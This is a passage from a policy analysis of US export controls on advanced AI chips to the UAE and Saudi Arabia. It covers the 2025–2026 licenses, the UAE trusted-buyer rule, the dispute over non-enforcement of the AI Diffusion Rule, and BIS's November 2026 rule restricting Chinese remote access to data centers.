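BIS issued the first licenses under the UAE agreement in October 2025, five months after the forum. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, they covered tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for data centers that American companies would operate, and none for G42. TechInformed, following Reuters, puts the value at several billion dollars and adds that the approval came after the UAE committed to a matching investment in the United States. On 3 November Microsoft announced that it would send Nvidia's top chips to the UAE as part of a $15.2 billion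 investment there (Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025)).

On 19 November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department did not list the requirements. Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still discussing them with the companies.

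Counted as single GPUs, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP. That is well over the doubled country cap, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company 2.69 billion from April 2026, less than five months after the licenses. G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 the press had reported for its first year. Six months after the forum, BIS had licensed each Gulf company for an amount much closer to the rule's limits than to the May plans.

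The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) attributes the approvals to a "Compute Diplomacy" that took shape during Trump's Gulf visit. The approvals came the same week the Saudi crown prince was in Washington. Humain used the occasion to announce a plan with Nvidia and Amazon for 150,000 chips in a new "AI Zone", Fortune (2025) reported. Humain also raised its overall goal to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Some of those would go to data centers in the United States, where Humain needed no export license.

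By August 2026 Humain was using AMD chips to serve customers in Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Its 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia followed in October. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation would begin late in the year. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had presented the first Humain order in Riyadh, resigned in November 2026. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, Hancock (2026) saw the upheaval at Nvidia as a risk to the Gulf's plans.

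### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE something the AI Diffusion Rule had never offered a Tier 2 country, which was access for named buyers without licenses or numerical limits. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country from group D:4 to the trusted group A:5 and listed who could receive advanced chips there license-free:

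- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must become American companies or apply again.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrects some press coverage that gave the impression that BIS had lifted the requirement for the whole country. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Saudi Arabia got no equivalent rule.

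BIS kept control over the remaining UAE buyers by using part of the AI Diffusion Rule, fourteen months after announcing the rule's rescission. The 2023 license requirement exempted countries in group A:5, so moving the UAE into that group would have ended the requirement for the UAE. But the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations, and the law firm Covington explains that BIS now relied on it to require licenses for the most powerful chips going to the UAE.

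BIS's release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), calls the new access consistent with the May 2025 framework. It also cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States and the UAE's renewed promise of matching investments in American data centers. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) links the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran.

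The rule drew particular criticism for a sentence in which BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about possible security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

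### The risk of diversion to China

Critics of the Gulf deals feared that someone in the Gulf might ship the chips on to China, or that a Chinese company might rent them over the internet. Hawkins and her colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever separate fully from China, despite its agreement to divest from Huawei. Representative John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead. The law firm Steptoe worried more generally that separate deals with individual governments would fragment the controls and make diversion easier.

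The administration responded in November 2025 with security and reporting conditions on the two companies' licenses. In the UAE rule, BIS also cited the country's export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. The reported plan offers some protection too, since American companies would operate four-fifths of the chips the UAE imports.

These measures address smuggling better than they address the renting of computing power. Microsoft is unlikely to let anyone remove its servers from Abu Dhabi, and regular reports on installed chips would make a large theft hard to hide. But neither safeguard prevents a Chinese company from renting computing power at the data center. BIS's guidance of 13 May 2025 did not restrict ordinary commercial AI training, so any restriction on it at G42 or Humain had to come from their license conditions. Commerce's statement did not disclose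 whether those conditions covered Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Rule had at least published the security standards that validated end users would have to meet.

License-free access weakens this safeguard further, because BIS normally attaches such conditions to a license. The companies on the UAE list still need a license if they know chips will go to a Chinese-headquartered company or serve a prohibited military use. For their other purchases, BIS no longer reviews each shipment in advance.

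## The promised replacement and the formal repeal of November 2026

For eighteen months after the announcement of 13 May 2025, exporters faced a rule that was still law but that BIS had said it would not enforce. In January 2026, Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the rule remained in the federal regulations and that the department had only "initiated" a rescission, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

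GAO was investigating because Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether Commerce should have sent its press release to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to reject it. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a rule, because Commerce had taken none of the steps that would complete it. But it found that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule, and that Commerce had never submitted it.

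Commerce had argued that it was only using its normal discretion over enforcement, and cited a Justice Department decision to prosecute everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO replied that the Justice Department's decision had not changed people's legal duties, whereas Commerce had suspended a whole set of duties for everyone. GAO also quoted Commerce's own claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which a purely internal instruction would not be expected to have.

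GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, so Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the decision to have little practical effect. In May 2025, Baker McKenzie had treated the rule's additions as effectively gone, but a year later another law firm, Pillsbury, was more cautious and told exporters to keep checking their sales against them. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a future administration could in principle pursue a sale from this period, though the seller would presumably answer that it had relied on the press release.

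### Chips for Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The uncertainty was most serious where the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten an older requirement. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the buyer was elsewhere. BIS had placed this requirement in section 744.23 of its regulations. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6 and absorbed it into the new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement.

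A distributor who wanted to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia in late 2025 might well have concluded that the sale was safe. The old section no longer covered those chips. The new section required a license for every buyer in Malaysia, but BIS had told its officials not to enforce that requirement. The same doubt did not arise for a Chinese subsidiary in Riyadh or Dubai, because sellers to the Gulf had needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule, whoever the buyer was.

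On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers still needed a license to sell the chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. BIS reasoned that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its policy of not enforcing that rule had never applied to it. In June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered products containing the chips.

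Officials continued to argue through the week about whether their own policy had let Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore obtain Blackwell chips without licenses, according to Tech Times' summary of a Bloomberg report. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same worry.

The AI Diffusion Rule was still in force, so the Malaysian sale needed a license however one read BIS's promise not to enforce the rule. The disagreement was about how far that promise extended, and there was evidence on both sides.

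BIS could point to its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which maintained a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. That presumption would have been pointless if those operations needed no license. Baker McKenzie had also understood in May 2025 that the license requirement survived, and lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) considered the guidance a clarification, not a new restriction.

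But the press release of May 2025 contained no exception for Chinese subsidiaries, and BIS received questions from companies that were unsure about this. BIS probably intended to keep the requirement all along, but it took a year to say so clearly. It also let "bona fide" data-center operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", without defining "bona fide". The law firm Hogan Lovells takes this to include operators who may have received chips without the required license.

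### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS promised a replacement in May 2025 but did not describe it. In the government's regulatory agenda for that spring, BIS said it intended to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and to issue "a more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad.

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which linked the draft to that agenda entry. The same month, Commerce said it would not return to a "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" rule. This ruled out reviving the Biden policy but left open what would replace it. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS had still issued no replacement in June.

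The eventual rule mainly addressed a different problem, Chinese companies' remote use of chips located in other countries. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that the administration was preparing such a rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal behind Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia.

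The administration was divided over how strict to be with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for being too soft, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly stalled new restrictions even though Trump had approved action three times (Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*). When BIS (2026) released the rule on 15 November, it stated, unusually, that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

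Trump did not fully commit to the result. Hours later he told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, and he warned of a possible "blow-up with China", according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026). BIS published the rule three days later, on 19 November, and it took effect the same day.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

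BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, 91 FR 74970) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, as BIS had promised eighteen months earlier. Like that rule, it is an interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It removes the worldwide license requirement, the country caps, several license exceptions and the control on model weights.

Some accounts describe this as a repeal of the whole rule, among them Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. BIS encouraged that reading by writing that it "formally rescinds" the regulations behind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is more accurate in saying that BIS removed most of it. Two parts remain:

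- A license exception for manufacturing, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing.
- The worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

The foreign direct product rule extends BIS's authority to some foreign-made chips. BIS needs this authority to control the resale of Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips from one Asian country to another, or their use in a data center in Brazil, because those chips may never have been in the United States.

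BIS also restored the country-based license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had folded into its worldwide requirement. It extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS threatened import restrictions and worse treatment under its export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

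BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is true of the caps, but hard to reconcile with what BIS did in 2026. In May it insisted on licenses for Chinese subsidiaries under the version of section 742.6 that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. In July it kept most buyers in the UAE under license by relying on the worldwide requirement.

### The new control on renting chips to Chinese companies

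BIS had long allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power that they could not import. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, it said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has not entirely abandoned this position. BIS now controls the chips according to what the data center will do with them, rather than treating the rental as an export.

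A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s, or 200 of the newer GB300s. BIS counts computing power across data centers that are linked and run as a single system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. BIS decides license applications case by case.

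The requirement can also apply long after a sale. If Humain installed 18,000 GB300s for Saudi customers and later rented 500 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it would need a license for the change of use, because the 500 chips have a total TPP of 30 million. It would not need one to rent out 150, with a total TPP of 9 million, provided it had no other Chinese customers on the same system. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

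Data centers that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

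Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-center projects with Chinese customers as "significant but contestable". According to Wiley's account of the older opinions, American export controls had not barred data centers from providing this kind of access. Morrison Foerster also expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for public comments. The method may be the harder problem for operators, because a cloud company's data centers are usually connected to each other.

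In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who had asked for guardrails on the Gulf deals, welcomed the rule as "an important step" toward keeping chips from hostile actors.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips they make are controlled data-center chips. It reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a license. This could affect designers in Saudi Arabia as well as in China.

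### Is this the promised replacement?

The November rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in the regulations, but it is a different kind of policy.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Every country, in three tiers | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five added countries |
| Buyers | Easier terms for companies from Tier 1 and for validated end users | Licenses for Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere; easier terms for American companies in the five added countries |
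| Uses | Few limits on ordinary commercial use, apart from security conditions for validated end users | Limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies |
| Quantity cap | 790 million TPP for a Tier 2 country, with separate limits for validated end users | None |
| Who needs a license | Sellers to any country, unless an exception or authorization applies | Sellers to the listed countries, to Chinese companies anywhere, and to data centers above the 12 million TPP threshold |

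Under the new rule, a data center needs a BIS license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, but it can provide as much as it likes to everyone else. The old caps limited how much computing power a country could accumulate, even if no Chinese company ever used it. BIS has given up that aim and is now trying to control who uses the chips, which requires it to know much more about what happens inside foreign data centers.

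India and Switzerland benefit most clearly from the formal repeal, since their companies no longer depend on a promise of non-enforcement to buy chips without a license. Malaysia's position is more awkward. Its companies needed no license before 2025, faced a cap under the AI Diffusion Rule, avoided the cap because the rule was not enforced, and now need licenses again, though without a fixed limit.

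The November 2026 regulation is arguably the promised replacement. BIS had said in 2025 that it would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and write new controls, and it did both in this regulation. It kept the parts of the old rule that it still found useful.

The case against treating the November rule as the promised replacement is stronger. BIS had promised a streamlined way to export American AI technology, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had spoken of an "inclusive strategy" with trusted countries. The November rule is mostly new restrictions and has no general procedure for a country to become trusted. BIS describes the rule as formalizing the rescission, but mentions neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor a replacement in its press release. The UAE rule of July 2026 is closer to what Kessler described, but it covers only one country.

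### Where Saudi Arabia and the UAE now stand

Saudi Arabia is back under the country-based controls of 2023, now with a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Humain still needs licenses for its advanced chips, and so does an American cloud company that wants to install them in Riyadh. The American company could install the same chips in Malaysia without a license if the seller met the reporting requirements. The country cap is now gone from the regulations as well as in practice.

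The UAE has better access, but its legal position is more complicated. The buyers named in the July rule can still receive advanced chips there without licenses. For everyone else in the country, BIS had relied on the worldwide license requirement, which it has now repealed. The country-based requirement it restored applies to country groups that the UAE left in July.

Taken alone, these changes would let every buyer in the UAE import advanced chips without a license, far more than BIS offered in July. BIS probably did not intend this, since it described the requirement for the five added countries as coming "in addition to the current license requirements" and announced no relaxation for the UAE in its summary. Unlisted buyers there still need licenses only if the regulations now contain a separate requirement for the UAE, but a seller would be unwise to assume that there is none.

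The control on data centers applies in both countries because BIS wrote it to cover facilities "wherever located". G42 or Microsoft needs a license to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP from Abu Dhabi, even if it needed none to import the chips. Before November 2026, any such limit in the Gulf had to come from the conditions of individual licenses. The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce authorized for Humain have about 175 times as much computing power as the 12 million TPP limit allows.
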